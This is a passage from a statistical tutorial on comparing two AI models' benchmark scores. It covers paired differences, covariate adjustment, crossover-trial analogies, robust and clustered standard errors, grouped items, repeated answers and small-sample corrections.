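The rule is also the same if the target is the fixed set of 400 items and the evaluator pairs on a random 200 of them. The selection of the 400 items then no longer adds uncertainty, which reduces the variance of both designs by the same amount. If the models answer deterministically, that amount is Var(D)/400, and the standard errors fall to 2.40 points for pairing and 3.37 for the adjusted split. Bai and colleagues note in their primer that an experimenter using a split design cannot take full advantage of this reduction, because it depends on the unobserved variance of the effect across units. With paired answers, that variance is the variance of D.

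### Pairs of different people

Trial statisticians have some results on "paired" experiments that seem to contradict the ones above, but they use the word differently. In a matched-pair trial, the experimenter finds two similar people, for instance of the same age and sex, and tosses a coin to decide which of them gets the treatment. Each person is observed under only one condition. The benchmark equivalent would be to find two similar questions and send one to each model.

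Fogarty (2016), in *Regression assisted inference for the average treatment effect in paired experiments*, writes the treated-minus-control difference in a pair as

difference = average effect in the pair ± (first person's level − second person's level)

In a matched-pair experiment, a coin flip decides which of two similar people gets the treatment. A person's level is the average of their outcomes with and without treatment. The coin determines whether the difference between the two people's levels is added to or subtracted from the estimated effect. The levels are rarely equal, even with careful matching, so the coin adds noise. If the two people also differ slightly in age, and age predicts the outcome, regression can remove some of that noise. When the pair is one item that both models answer, the two levels are identical, so the coin has no effect and adds no noise for regression to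 remove.

Fogarty studied two regressions for paired experiments. The first predicts each pair's outcome difference from the difference between the two people's covariates. In large samples, its intercept is never less precise than the plain average of the outcome differences, even if the linear model is wrong. The second regression adds each pair's average covariate, measured from the overall mean. This doesn't improve precision further, because a pair's average age, for example, is the same whichever person is treated. An item's difficulty is like that average because it is the same for both models. The difference in difficulty is therefore zero, which leaves only the kind of covariate that Fogarty proved does not help.

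The gain from adjustment can be large when each pair consists of two different people. Fogarty ran simulations in which the regression received only distorted versions of the covariates that determined the outcomes. With 100 pairs, the typical error of the adjusted estimate was still only about 55% of the unadjusted estimate's. The gain was less reliable in small trials. With 25 pairs and a treatment effect that varied between people, the median ratio of adjusted to unadjusted error was 81%, and in some simulated trials the adjusted estimate's error was about a quarter larger than the unadjusted estimate's.

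The Lin regression loses its guarantee in these trials. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Covariate adjustment in experiments with matched pairs* that it has the same large-sample variance as the regression with a shared slope, and that both can be less precise than no adjustment. Interactions make no difference because half of the people receive each treatment. Both regressions can lose precision because they estimate their slopes from all the data, although matching has already removed most of the differences between groups of people and left only the differences within pairs to chance.

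Suppose an evaluator pairs different questions on the same subject, sends one of each pair to each model, and adjusts for length. Within a subject, each extra 100 words lowers scores by 5 points. Across the whole benchmark, each extra 100 words goes with scores 10 points higher, because the subjects with longer questions happen to be easier. Any gap in length between A's questions and B's arises within subjects, so the right slope is −5. The Lin regression uses roughly +10 and so corrects in the wrong direction. By the parabola from the proof of the guarantee, this adds eight times as much variance as the right slope would have removed.

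The remedy is to include a separate constant for each pair, known as a pair fixed effect. The regression then estimates its slope only from differences within pairs. Bai and colleagues proved that this restores the guarantee and gives the most precise of all linear adjustments for the chosen covariates. The estimate equals the one from Fogarty's regression on within-pair differences.

When both models answer every item on a benchmark, all these regressions give the average of D. Even a badly chosen slope doesn't change the estimate, because it multiplies the difference in average item difficulty between the models, which is zero. If the analyst adds a constant for each item, the item's difficulty becomes redundant and the software drops it. Bai and colleagues give a large-sample version of this result, in which adjusting only for the characteristics used to form the pairs leaves the estimate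 essentially unchanged when the regression includes pair fixed effects.

### Patients who receive both treatments

A closer analogy is the crossover trial, in which every patient receives both treatments in a random order, just as every item is given to both models. If neither the order nor the timing of the treatments matters, *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* recommends an analysis that amounts to the paired difference. It subtracts each patient's result on B from their result on A, then uses the mean and standard error of those differences. Schoen and Wopereis (2020), in *A new randomization procedure based on multiple covariates*, list crossover designs among the standard ways to deal with chance imbalances in patients' characteristics, as an alternative to stratification or regression adjustment.

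The precision gain also has the same form. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that if all outcomes have equal variance and a patient's two outcomes have correlation ρ, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 as many patients as a trial that gives each patient one treatment. The correlation of 0.45 in the example gives about 28%, which matches the ratio of 400 shared items to the 1,444 items in two separate samples of 722.

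The analogy requires that there be no carry-over, meaning that the first treatment must not affect the outcome under the second. Shi and Ye's main example is an HIV-prevention trial that compared a monthly vaginal ring with a daily pill. Participants who start with the ring, which needs little effort, may find it harder to get used to taking a pill every day. Two models that answer questions in separate sessions cannot affect each other like this, but a coding agent that works in the same folder as an earlier one might find the earlier agent's solution. Starting each agent from a fresh copy of the task serves the same purpose as the "washout" period between treatments in a drug trial.

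A crossover trial gives each patient both treatments, much as both models answer every item. Covariate adjustment can improve the trial's precision, but only with a covariate that predicts how patients change between the periods for reasons other than the treatment. Shi and Ye subtract each patient's second-period outcome from the first-period outcome, then use the Lin estimator to compare these differences between the patients who had one order and those who had the other. Suppose that the treatment works better in older patients, and that age doesn't otherwise predict the change between periods. The difference then rises with age among patients who receive the treatment first and falls at the same rate among those who receive it second. With equal numbers in the two orders, these slopes cancel in the combined coefficient, so adjusting for age gains nothing.

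Shi and Ye illustrate this with a simulation in which three covariates all affect the outcome in the first period. In one version, the third has no effect in the second period. Adjustment then reduces the large-sample variance of the crossover estimate from 3 to 2 (the variance of a single estimate is this number divided by the number of patients). If the analyst uses only the first period, so that each patient contributes one treatment, adjustment reduces it from 16 to 4. By their formula, if the third covariate had the same effect in both periods, the crossover variance would be 2 with or without adjustment. A benchmark has no periods, so adjustment cannot gain precision from covariate effects that differ between them.

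*Unbiased and Efficient Estimation of Causal Treatment Effects in Cross-over Trials* (Madsen, Scheike and Pipper, 2022) shows the cancellation with a formula that takes the average within-patient difference and subtracts a correction built from a regression's predictions. With two periods, the prediction for each treatment gets a weight of +1/2 in the period when the patient received that treatment and −1/2 in the other. If a covariate has the same value and the same effect in both periods, its contributions cancel exactly for every patient.

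They apply this to trials that check whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, where doctors measure a new baseline before each dose. A patient's baseline can differ between the two periods, so it does not cancel when one period's outcome is subtracted from the other's, and adjusting for it can improve precision. The 2024 review *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* reports a similar recommendation by Mehrotra to regress each patient's difference in outcomes on the difference in baselines.

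To gain precision in the same way, an evaluator would need a covariate that can differ between the two models' answers to the same item. An item's difficulty, length and subject are the same for both models, but the prompt wording can differ if the evaluator randomly draws one of several wordings for each answer. Model A might then get the clearer wording more often than model B by chance, and adjusting for wording would remove the noise from that imbalance.

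## Does the robust standard error account for which items were chosen?

Adding item difficulty to the regression of the paired differences leaves model A's estimated lead at 10 points but lowers the reported standard error from 2.40 to 2.36 points. For the item-population target, 2.36 is too low because the calculation assumes that the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items is fixed, when a new sample of items would have a slightly different mix. This hardly matters in the running example, but if a covariate explained half the variance of the paired differences, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true difference only about 83% of the time.

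### The sandwich formula

Every coefficient in a least-squares regression is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the regressors. In a plain difference in means, for instance, each of A's scores has weight 1/n_A and each of B's has weight −1/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. The robust variance of a coefficient is

robust variance = sum over rows of (weight × residual)²

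In matrix form this is (X′X)⁻¹ X′ diag(e²) X (X′X)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of regressors and diag(e²) is the diagonal matrix of squared residuals. It is called a "sandwich" because (X′X)⁻¹ appears on both sides.

The ordinary formula replaces each squared residual with an average over all rows, which is safe only if the noise is equally large everywhere. The ASA Covariate Adjustment Working Group's *Covariate Adjustment for Linear Models* (2024), a tutorial from a group within the American Statistical Association, works out the consequence for two groups:

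ordinary variance = Var(A)/n_B + Var(B)/n_A

robust variance = Var(A)/n_A + Var(B)/n_B

The ordinary formula divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. It agrees with the robust formula when the groups are the same size, but it gives too small a standard error when the smaller group has more variable outcomes.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, tested both standard error formulas on user data from ByteDance. They made outcomes more variable in one group than in the other, then assigned users at random 10,000 times with no true effect. A valid test at the 5% level should find an effect at most 5% of the time in this setting. With the ordinary formula, the test found one 2.3% of the time when a quarter of users received the treatment and 6.8% when three quarters did. With the robust formula, the rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.6%.

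### A fixed set of items

Lin proved what the robust formula estimates when random assignment is the only source of chance. Let p again be the share of the n items that go to model A, and take each model's residuals from its own regression line. In large samples, the robust variance of the Lin estimator approaches

[Var(residual of A)/p + Var(residual of B)/(1 − p)] / n

The true variance is this amount minus Var(residual of A − residual of B)/n. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so the robust standard error is never too small. It is correct when the covariate explains all the item-to-item variation in A's lead.

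If 200 of the 400 items go at random to each of two models that answer deterministically, the robust standard error is 4.12 points. The true standard error for the fixed-set target is 3.37 points.

Freedman's deeper objection to robust standard errors was that a wrong regression model may have meaningless coefficients, and an accurate standard error for a meaningless number is of little use. Gao and Ding (2026) take up this objection in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*. Lin answers that the objection doesn't apply to a randomised experiment, because there the coefficient on the group estimates the average effect even when the straight line fits badly.

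### The covariate mean varies too

Lin's theorem treats the covariate mean as fixed. As Lin notes in a remark, if the units are a random sample from a larger population, their covariate mean varies from sample to sample, and the robust formula leaves out this variation.

The Lin estimate is the gap between the two fitted lines at the sample's average covariate, so it shifts with that average whenever the slopes differ. In the example, the slopes differ by 16 points. If half of all items in the population are hard, the share of hard items in a random sample of 400 has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A sample with 52.5% hard items would raise A's expected lead by 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4 points, but the regression software treats the observed share as a known constant.

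The ASA Covariate Adjustment Working Group derives the missing amount from the law of total variance. The variance of an estimate equals its average variance among samples with the same covariates, plus the variance that arises because the covariates themselves change. The robust formula estimates the former and omits the latter, which is (α − β)²Var(x̄), or (α − β)²V/n. Here α and β are again the two models' slopes, and V is the covariate's variance. The corrected formula for two randomised groups, from Ye and colleagues, is

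squared standard error = [Var(residual of A)/p + Var(residual of B)/(1 − p) + (α − β)²V] / n

The last part in the bracket is the slope-difference term. Ye and colleagues state their formula for the estimation error multiplied by √n, so they don't divide by n. An analyst who copied their formula unchanged would get a standard error 20 times too large for 400 items. Gao and Ding give the correction already divided by n.

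ANCOVA doesn't need the extra term because its shared slope makes the fitted lines parallel, so the gap between them is the same at every covariate value. Gao and Ding proved that when the units are a random sample, the usual robust standard error is correct in large samples for a model with a shared slope, but too small for a model with separate slopes that differ.

They also consider a target between the two in the running example: the average difference over new items whose covariates match those of the benchmark. For that target, the usual robust standard error is correct or too large. For the random split of 400 items, the three cases are:

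| What the claim is about | True standard error | Robust standard error, separate slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly these 400 items (deterministic answers) | 3.37 points | 4.12 points: too large |
| New items, exactly half of them hard | 4.12 points | 4.12 points: correct |
| New items sampled at random from the population | 4.14 points | 4.12 points: too small |

The correction remains valid if the relationship with the covariate is curved. It accounts for the variation in the effect that the fitted lines capture, and the robust formula already includes the variation they miss, because that variation stays in the residuals. *Inference with weights* (2025) gives this explanation and extends the correction beyond randomised trials.

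The US FDA's final guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), reflects this distinction. It recommends considering the sandwich formula for models without interactions between treatment and covariates. For models with interactions, it refers readers to other methods, including Ye and colleagues', and it also allows an appropriate bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials* (2024), a paper on vaccine trials in infants, says that Lin's variance formula cannot be used for claims about a larger population. Ye and colleagues warn that standard software doesn't produce valid standard errors for this purpose, and they supply an R package, RobinCar, that does.

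### How much the missing term matters in a split design

The ASA group simulated 1,000 trials of 200 patients each, with a slope of 2 under treatment and 1 under control. The covariate and the noise both had a variance of 1. The corrected formula gives the estimate a variance of 4/200 + 1/200 = 0.025, a fifth of which comes from the slope-difference term. Across the simulated trials, the variance of the estimates was 0.0275. RobinCar's average estimate of the variance was 0.0250, compared with 0.0206 for the sandwich formula and 0.0202 for the ordinary formula.

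Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gives a short R function that returns both the usual and the corrected standard error, and tests it on 500 simulated subjects whose outcomes are nonlinear in the covariate. In this setup, the large-sample formulas give a standard error of 0.136 without the correction and 0.150 with it. A nominal 95% interval using the uncorrected standard error would cover the true effect about 92.5% of the time.

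Zhang and colleagues tested the same problem on ByteDance's data. Technology companies adjust their experiments for users' earlier behaviour, a method they call CUPED, and the version with a separate slope for each group is equivalent to the Lin estimator in large samples. To limit the damage from a bad product change, a platform often selects a random fraction of its users and randomises only those. The authors drew 10,000 users from populations of three sizes, gave half of them the treatment, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times for each population:

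| Users in the population | Fraction sampled | Coverage before correction | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 94.82% | 95.45% |
| 40,000 | 25% | 94.62% | 95.22% |
| 80,000 | 12.5% | 94.33% | 95.03% |

These errors are small. With 10,000 repetitions, chance alone moves a coverage rate by about 0.2 points, so only the 94.33% rate is clearly below 95%.

The paper's theory also explains the trend. If q is the fraction of the population that enters the experiment, the usual variance estimate differs from the true variance by

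[q × Var(effect) − (α − β)²V] / n

where Var(effect) is the variance of the treatment effect across units. When the whole population takes part, q is 1 and the difference is the excess from Lin's theorem, so the standard error is never too small. As q approaches zero, only the missing term remains.

Dividing the bracket by Var(effect) turns its second part into the R-squared of the difference, the share of the variation in the effect that the covariate explains. The usual standard error is therefore too small when the sampled fraction is below this R-squared. In the running example, the R-squared is 0.0064/0.23, or 2.8%. If the models answer deterministically, the usual standard error is too small only when the 400 items come from a population of more than about 14,400.

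The errors were far larger in a test with three groups. Suppose a platform randomises users among a control and two treatments, and an analyst compares the control with one of the treatments. The analyst can centre the covariate on the mean of all users in the experiment or on the mean of the two groups in the comparison. The two-group mean changes with each random assignment, and the usual formula omits that variation. More than half of ByteDance's experiments have at least two treatment groups, so the choice comes up often. With no true effect, the false-positive rates at the 5% level were:

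| Share of users in the third group | Centred on two groups | Centred on two groups, corrected | Centred on all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.46% | 4.64% | 4.18% |
| 33% | 13.72% | 4.41% | 3.81% |
| 20% | 9.48% | 4.19% | 3.59% |

The correction makes the test valid again but doesn't recover the lost precision. With half the users in the third group, the corrected test detected a real effect 36% of the time, compared with 68% for the test that centred on all three groups.

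A false-positive rate of 18.46% implies that the usual formula estimated only about 46% of the true variance. When the third group holds half the users, the two groups being compared are a random half of everyone, as in the first row of the sampling test. The missing term takes the same form in both cases, so the slopes must have differed much more, relative to the noise, in the three-group data. The size of the error therefore depends on the data as well as the design, and a small error in one experiment doesn't mean it will be small in another.

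An evaluator who divides an item bank at random among three models and then compares two of them faces the same choice, and should centre on the mean of the whole bank. If all three models answer every item, the two means are identical, so the choice makes no difference.

### The regression on paired differences

When both models answer every item, the missing term has an especially simple form. The intercept in the regression of D on the centred covariate is the average of D, so each item has weight 1/n. The basic robust variance of the intercept is therefore the sum of the squared residuals divided by n². R-squared is the share of the variance of D that the line explains, which leaves

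robust variance = (1 − R²) × Var(D) / n

The slope here is α − β, so the slope-difference term is slope² × V/n. But slope² × V is exactly the variance that the line explains, R² × Var(D). Adding the term gives

(1 − R²) × Var(D)/n + R² × Var(D)/n = Var(D)/n

This is the square of the paired standard error. In the example, 0.2236/400 + 0.0064/400 = 0.23/400. The identity holds for any benchmark size and any number of covariates. After the correction, the regression gives the same estimate and standard error as the mean and standard deviation of D, so the analyst gains nothing by including the covariate.

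The 2.36 points do measure a narrower uncertainty, about new items of which exactly half are hard, as in the middle row of the earlier table. The rule about the sampled fraction also applies here. If the models answer deterministically and the benchmark contains a fraction q of a finite population of items, the true variance is (1 − q) × Var(D)/n. The robust formula has R² in place of q, so it gives too small a variance when q is below R².

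For a population much larger than the benchmark, the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 1.96 × √(1 − R²) of zero:

| R-squared of the difference | Reported standard error, as a share of the correct one | True coverage | False-positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
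| 0.3 | 83.7% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 83.4% | 16.6% |

A larger benchmark doesn't help. The reported and the correct standard errors both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their ratio stays the same.

An R-squared of 0.3 would require a strong covariate. If the variance of D stayed at 0.23, A's lead would have to differ by about 53 points between easy and hard items, instead of 16. An R-squared of 0.5 would require a difference of about 68 points. An analyst could reach such values more easily with many covariates, or with covariates made from the models' own outputs, although the latter raise other problems. Adding a covariate never lowers R-squared, so even an irrelevant one will usually make the basic robust standard error a little smaller.

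Answer noise limits how far the uncorrected formula can reduce coverage. In the case from Wang's measurements where noise made up four fifths of the variance of D, the R-squared of the difference could not exceed 0.2, and coverage could not fall below about 92%. Averaging repeated answers raises the limit on R-squared, so coverage can fall further.

### Two rows per item

Analysts often store benchmark results with one row per answer, which gives 800 rows for the example. They then regress the score on the model, perhaps with a covariate, and ask for robust standard errors. They can also ask for cluster-robust standard errors, which allow the two rows for an item to be correlated. In R's notation, `+` adds the covariate with a common slope and `*` gives each model its own slope. With `hard` centred on its mean, every version estimates A's lead at 10 points, but the standard errors differ:

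| Regression | Robust, not clustered | Clustered by item |
|---|---|---|
| `score ~ model` | 3.22 points | 2.40 points |
| `score ~ model + hard` | 2.93 points | 2.40 points |
| `score ~ model * hard` | 2.91 points | 2.36 points |

These figures leave out the small-sample factors that programs apply, which change them only slightly here.

The left-hand column ignores the pairing. The unclustered formula squares each row's weighted residual separately, as if 800 different items had produced the 800 scores. The clustered formula adds up the weighted residuals within each item before squaring:

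clustered variance = sum over items of (residual of A − residual of B)² / n²

where n is the number of items. Expanding the square produces a cross term, −2 × residual of A × residual of B, which accounts for the covariance between the models. Clustering usually makes a standard error larger, because rows that share an influence carry less information than independent ones. Here it makes the standard error smaller, because the two rows have weights of opposite sign and the shared influence cancels.

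For the regression without a covariate, the match with the paired analysis is exact. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, proved that when every cluster has the same regressors, a standard version of the clustered t-statistic equals the t-statistic computed from one contrast per cluster. With one row per model for each item, that contrast is D, so the result is the ordinary paired t-test, with 399 degrees of freedom for 400 items. (Questions that share a passage need larger clusters than single items.)

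A common slope also gives the paired standard error. It subtracts the same amount from both models' scores on an item, so the residual of A minus the residual of B equals D minus its average. Separate slopes subtract different amounts, which removes the part of D that difficulty explains from the difference between the residuals, so the standard error is again 2.36 points.

This reverses the usual advice. In a split design, adjusting with a common slope can increase the standard error. Zhang and colleagues report that about 0.1% of ByteDance's experiments had standard errors more than three times as large with one form of common-slope adjustment as with no adjustment. When both models answer every item, the common slope cannot change the estimate, and clustering by item gives the right standard error for the item-population target.

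An analyst who wants the separate slopes, perhaps to show where A's lead comes from, can keep them and add slope² × V/n to the clustered variance, where n is the number of items (400), not rows (800). Gao and Ding derived this kind of correction for experiments that assign whole clusters, such as classrooms, to one treatment.

Software for randomised trials doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ye and colleagues' formula includes the slope-difference term but assumes that each row is a different unit, so it doesn't account for the pairing. Applied to the 800 rows, it gives a standard error of 2.93 points.

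Some analysts instead include a separate constant for every item. The ordinary standard error from that regression is exactly the paired one. The basic robust formula, without clustering, gives half the correct variance and a standard error of 1.70 points, because the item constants split each item's deviation evenly between its two rows. Clustering by item corrects this, but some programs then apply a small-sample factor that counts all 400 constants as estimated quantities, which roughly doubles the variance and gives a standard error of about 3.40 points.

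The bootstrap also works if the analyst resamples items and keeps each item's two scores together. With separate slopes, the analyst must also recompute the covariate mean in every resample, which gives a standard error of about 2.40 points. Keeping the original mean gives about 2.36 points because it again treats the benchmark's mix of items as fixed.

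## What do grouped items, repeated answers and small benchmarks do to the standard error?

The paired standard error treats the items as independent draws from a population, but developers often collect items in groups. A reading test has several questions about each passage, and MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, consists of 2,500 translations of 250 problems. A model that misreads a passage may answer several questions wrong, so four questions about one passage usually provide less information about the model than four questions about different passages.

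### Adding up within groups

For claims about new passages, the standard error has to allow for correlation between the differences within a passage. Miller gives a cluster-robust formula for this:

clustered standard error = √[sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²] / n

Here n is still the number of items, and a deviation is D on one item minus the average D. Take 12 questions on four passages, with an average D of 0.25:

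| Passage | D on its three questions | Sum of deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, +1 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 2 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −1, 0, 0 | −1.75 | 3.06 |

The squares add up to 8.75, so the clustered standard error is √8.75/12, or 0.25. Squaring each of the 12 deviations separately gives a total of 4.25 and a standard error of 0.17. This leaves out the products of deviations from the same passage, which are mostly positive here because A's lead is concentrated in the first passage.

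If every group has m items and the correlation between two differences in the same group is ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. If the 400 items in the running example were four questions on each of 100 passages, with ρ = 0.2, the variance would be 1.6 times as large and the standard error would rise from 2.40 to 3.04 points.

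Most published comparisons of clustered and naive standard errors concern one model's average score. Miller found that clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models were 3.05 times the naive ones on the reading benchmark DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on the reading benchmark RACE-H. Mandujano Reyes simulated 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in three settings. The ratio was largest where the groups were biggest and scores within them were most strongly correlated. The ratio for a paired difference may well be smaller, because a passage that is equally hard for both models cancels out of D. It will be large if whole passages favour one model, so the evaluator has to compute it from the differences.

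### Which labels define a group

Grouping matters when a new benchmark would contain new groups. A new reading test would have new passages, but a new edition of a general knowledge test would probably cover the same subjects. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the difference on MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. The score varied 2.87 times as much when each simulated benchmark contained only 12 of the combinations as when the mix stayed fixed. With a fixed mix, ordinary intervals that ignored the combinations covered the true score 99% of the time. If a test always covers the same subjects, clustering by subject would therefore make the interval wider than necessary.

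A subject label does not replace the item label either. In Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro study, a mixed model (a regression with random effects for groups) that included subject but not question was no more precise than an unpaired comparison. The two AI models share the subject effect, so it drops out of their difference, and the regression then treats the remaining differences among questions as independent noise in each AI model's scores. Adding an effect for each question nearly restored the paired precision, but the small remaining gap affected one conclusion. After a correction for 15 comparisons, the paired test found a significant difference between two of the AI models, but the mixed model did not, because its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

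### Clustering at the wrong level

An analyst can also cluster standard errors by groups that are too small. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, studied trials that match villages in pairs, treat one village in each pair and collect data on many residents. Economists usually analyse such trials with a separate constant for each pair and cluster the standard errors by village. With this method, a test at the 5% level can find an effect as often as 16.5% of the time when the treatment has none.

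The pair constants cause this error just as item constants do when the analyst doesn't cluster by item. The formula gives only half of the correct variance, and clustering by pair corrects this. In 371 regressions from paired trials, clustering by pair reduced the number of effects significant at the 5% level by a third.

In a benchmark, the passage corresponds to the pair, and one model's answers about that passage correspond to a village. With 100 passages, four questions each and two models, there are 800 rows. If an analyst includes a constant for each passage and clusters by the combination of model and passage, the estimated variance is half the correct value, as in the trials. The usual software adjustment for the number of coefficients raises this estimate by only about 14%, and the false-positive rate is still about 14%. Clustering by passage corrects the underestimate. It also accounts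 for the correlation between the two models' scores on an item, because both scores belong to the same passage.

### How many groups are enough

The formula estimates the variance from the group totals, so its accuracy depends on the number of groups. With few groups, the estimate is too small on average and also varies a lot from sample to sample. If the groups are equal in size and their totals are roughly normal, two changes correct for this. The analyst multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Without these changes, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth less often:

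| Groups | Coverage without the changes | Multiplier to use instead of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |

For the four passages above, the corrected standard error is 0.28 and the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval for A's lead runs from −0.66 to 1.16. This includes zero, so four passages are too few to tell which model is better. With 50 similar groups, the basic formula is nearly right, but if a few groups hold most of the items, the effective number of groups is smaller than the actual number.

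Qiu tested a related method on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Each simulated benchmark had 100 problems. As the number of templates fell from 100 to 10, the standard deviation of one model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and the coverage of ordinary intervals fell from 99% to 51%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates covered the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The 85% figure is lower than the table suggests, perhaps because the 10 templates were spread over three difficulty levels. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories, the equivalent bootstrap covered the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

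Adding questions to each group doesn't solve this. By Qiu's calculation, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. Qiu instead proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, which is 2.8 with 10 problems per template and ρ = 0.74. On benchmarks with 10 to 50 templates, the widened intervals covered the true value 93% to 98% of the time. To compare two models, the evaluator would need ρ for the differences between their scores, a case Qiu did not test.

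### Repeated answers to one item

When a model answers the same item several times, the answers form another kind of group. Averaging K answers per item divides the variance from answer noise by K and leaves the variance from item noise unchanged. The analyst can average each model's answers to an item, subtract one average from the other, and compute the paired standard error from these differences. This standard error accounts for both kinds of noise without measuring them separately. Clustering all the answers by item gives the same result if every item has the same number of answers.

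Miller warns against treating all the answers as independent. In the running example, suppose that answer noise makes up four fifths of the variance of D, the share implied by Wang's typical figures for MATH500:

| Answers per item, from each model | Correct standard error | If every answer counts as a new item | R-squared of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 points | 2.40 points | 2.8% |
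| 4 | 1.52 points | 1.20 points | 7.0% |
| 16 | 1.20 points | 0.60 points | 11.1% |
| Unlimited | 1.07 points | 0 | 13.9% |

With 16 answers per item, a nominal 95% interval from the third column would cover the true difference for new items only about 67% of the time.

The last column rises because averaging shrinks the total variance, while the amount the difficulty label explains stays at 0.0064. Difficulty therefore explains a larger share of the variance in the differences, and leaving out the slope-difference term does more harm. The harm is still small in this example, with coverage falling from 94.6% to 93.1% at most.

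Estimating the item noise alone takes a further correction. With K answers per item, the variance of the averaged differences still contains 1/K of the answer noise. In the example with four answers per item, this variance is 0.092, twice the true item noise of 0.046. More items don't remove this bias, because it affects every item. Wang estimates the answer noise from the spread of answers within items and subtracts 1/K of it. In a test with five answers per MATH500 question, estimates without the correction had errors of around 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The paired standard error doesn't need this correction, because the remaining answer noise is part of the uncertainty it measures.

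Setting the sampling temperature to zero also removes answer noise, but Miller advises against it. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature, so the evaluator gains no precision and can no longer gain any by averaging repeated answers to the same question.

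### Leverage and the cost of a covariate

On small benchmarks, robust standard errors tend to be too small even when the items are independent. They use residuals to measure noise, but least squares chooses the line that minimizes the squared residuals, so the residuals understate the noise around the true line. The shortfall for each item depends on its leverage, h, which is how much its fitted value rises when its outcome rises by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all items add up to the number of coefficients in the regression. When the noise variance is the same for every item, an item's expected squared residual is (1 − h) times that variance.

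Statistical software offers several corrections, labelled HC for "heteroskedasticity-consistent":

| Version | Change to the basic formula (HC0) |
|---|---|
| HC1 | Multiply the variance by n/(n − k), where k is the number of coefficients |
| HC2 | Divide each squared residual by (1 − h) |
| HC3 | Divide each squared residual by (1 − h)² |

HC2 removes the bias exactly if the noise has the same variance for every item. HC3 makes a larger correction and usually overestimates the standard error. In a regression of D on a constant alone, every item has leverage 1/n, and HC2 gives the usual paired standard error, with n − 1 in the variance. With 20 items, the HC3 standard error is 2.6% larger than that.

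The versions differ more when a covariate marks only a few items. Suppose the covariate marks items that contain a diagram, and 2 of 30 do. The regression fits those two items with their own average, so each has leverage 1/2 and its squared residual is on average half the error variance. HC2 doubles the squared residual and HC3 quadruples it. If only one item contains a diagram, its leverage is 1 and its residual is always zero. The basic formula then treats that item as free of noise, and HC2 and HC3 are undefined because they divide zero by zero.

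Each extra covariate raises the total leverage by 1. With 30 items and five irrelevant covariates, k is 6 and the basic robust variance of the average difference is 20% too small on average, although the estimate has not changed. HC2 corrects this bias. But adding the slope-difference term to HC2 makes the variance about 17% too large on average, because irrelevant covariates appear to explain some of the differences by chance. It is simpler to leave the covariates out and use the paired standard error.

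In a split design, covariates change the estimate. With 20 items per model, adding one irrelevant covariate, with a separate slope for each model, raises the true variance of the Lin estimate by roughly 3%, but the variance given by the basic robust formula falls by about 5%. A weak covariate can therefore appear to improve precision while actually reducing it.

None of these corrections accounts for the variability of the standard error itself, so the analyst uses a t distribution, with n − 1 degrees of freedom for a plain paired comparison. The multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.09 with 20 items and 2.26 with 10. High-leverage items reduce the effective degrees of freedom further. CR2, a version of HC2 for groups, usually comes with a degrees-of-freedom adjustment for this. Qiu lists CR2 among the standard remedies for having few groups, but notes that it still relies on the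 groups in the sample.

### When the normal approximation fails

Scores of 0 or 1 add another problem, because their average may be far from normally distributed in a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items for models whose true accuracy was spread evenly between 0% and 100%. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer items. If a model gets every item right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. They also found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

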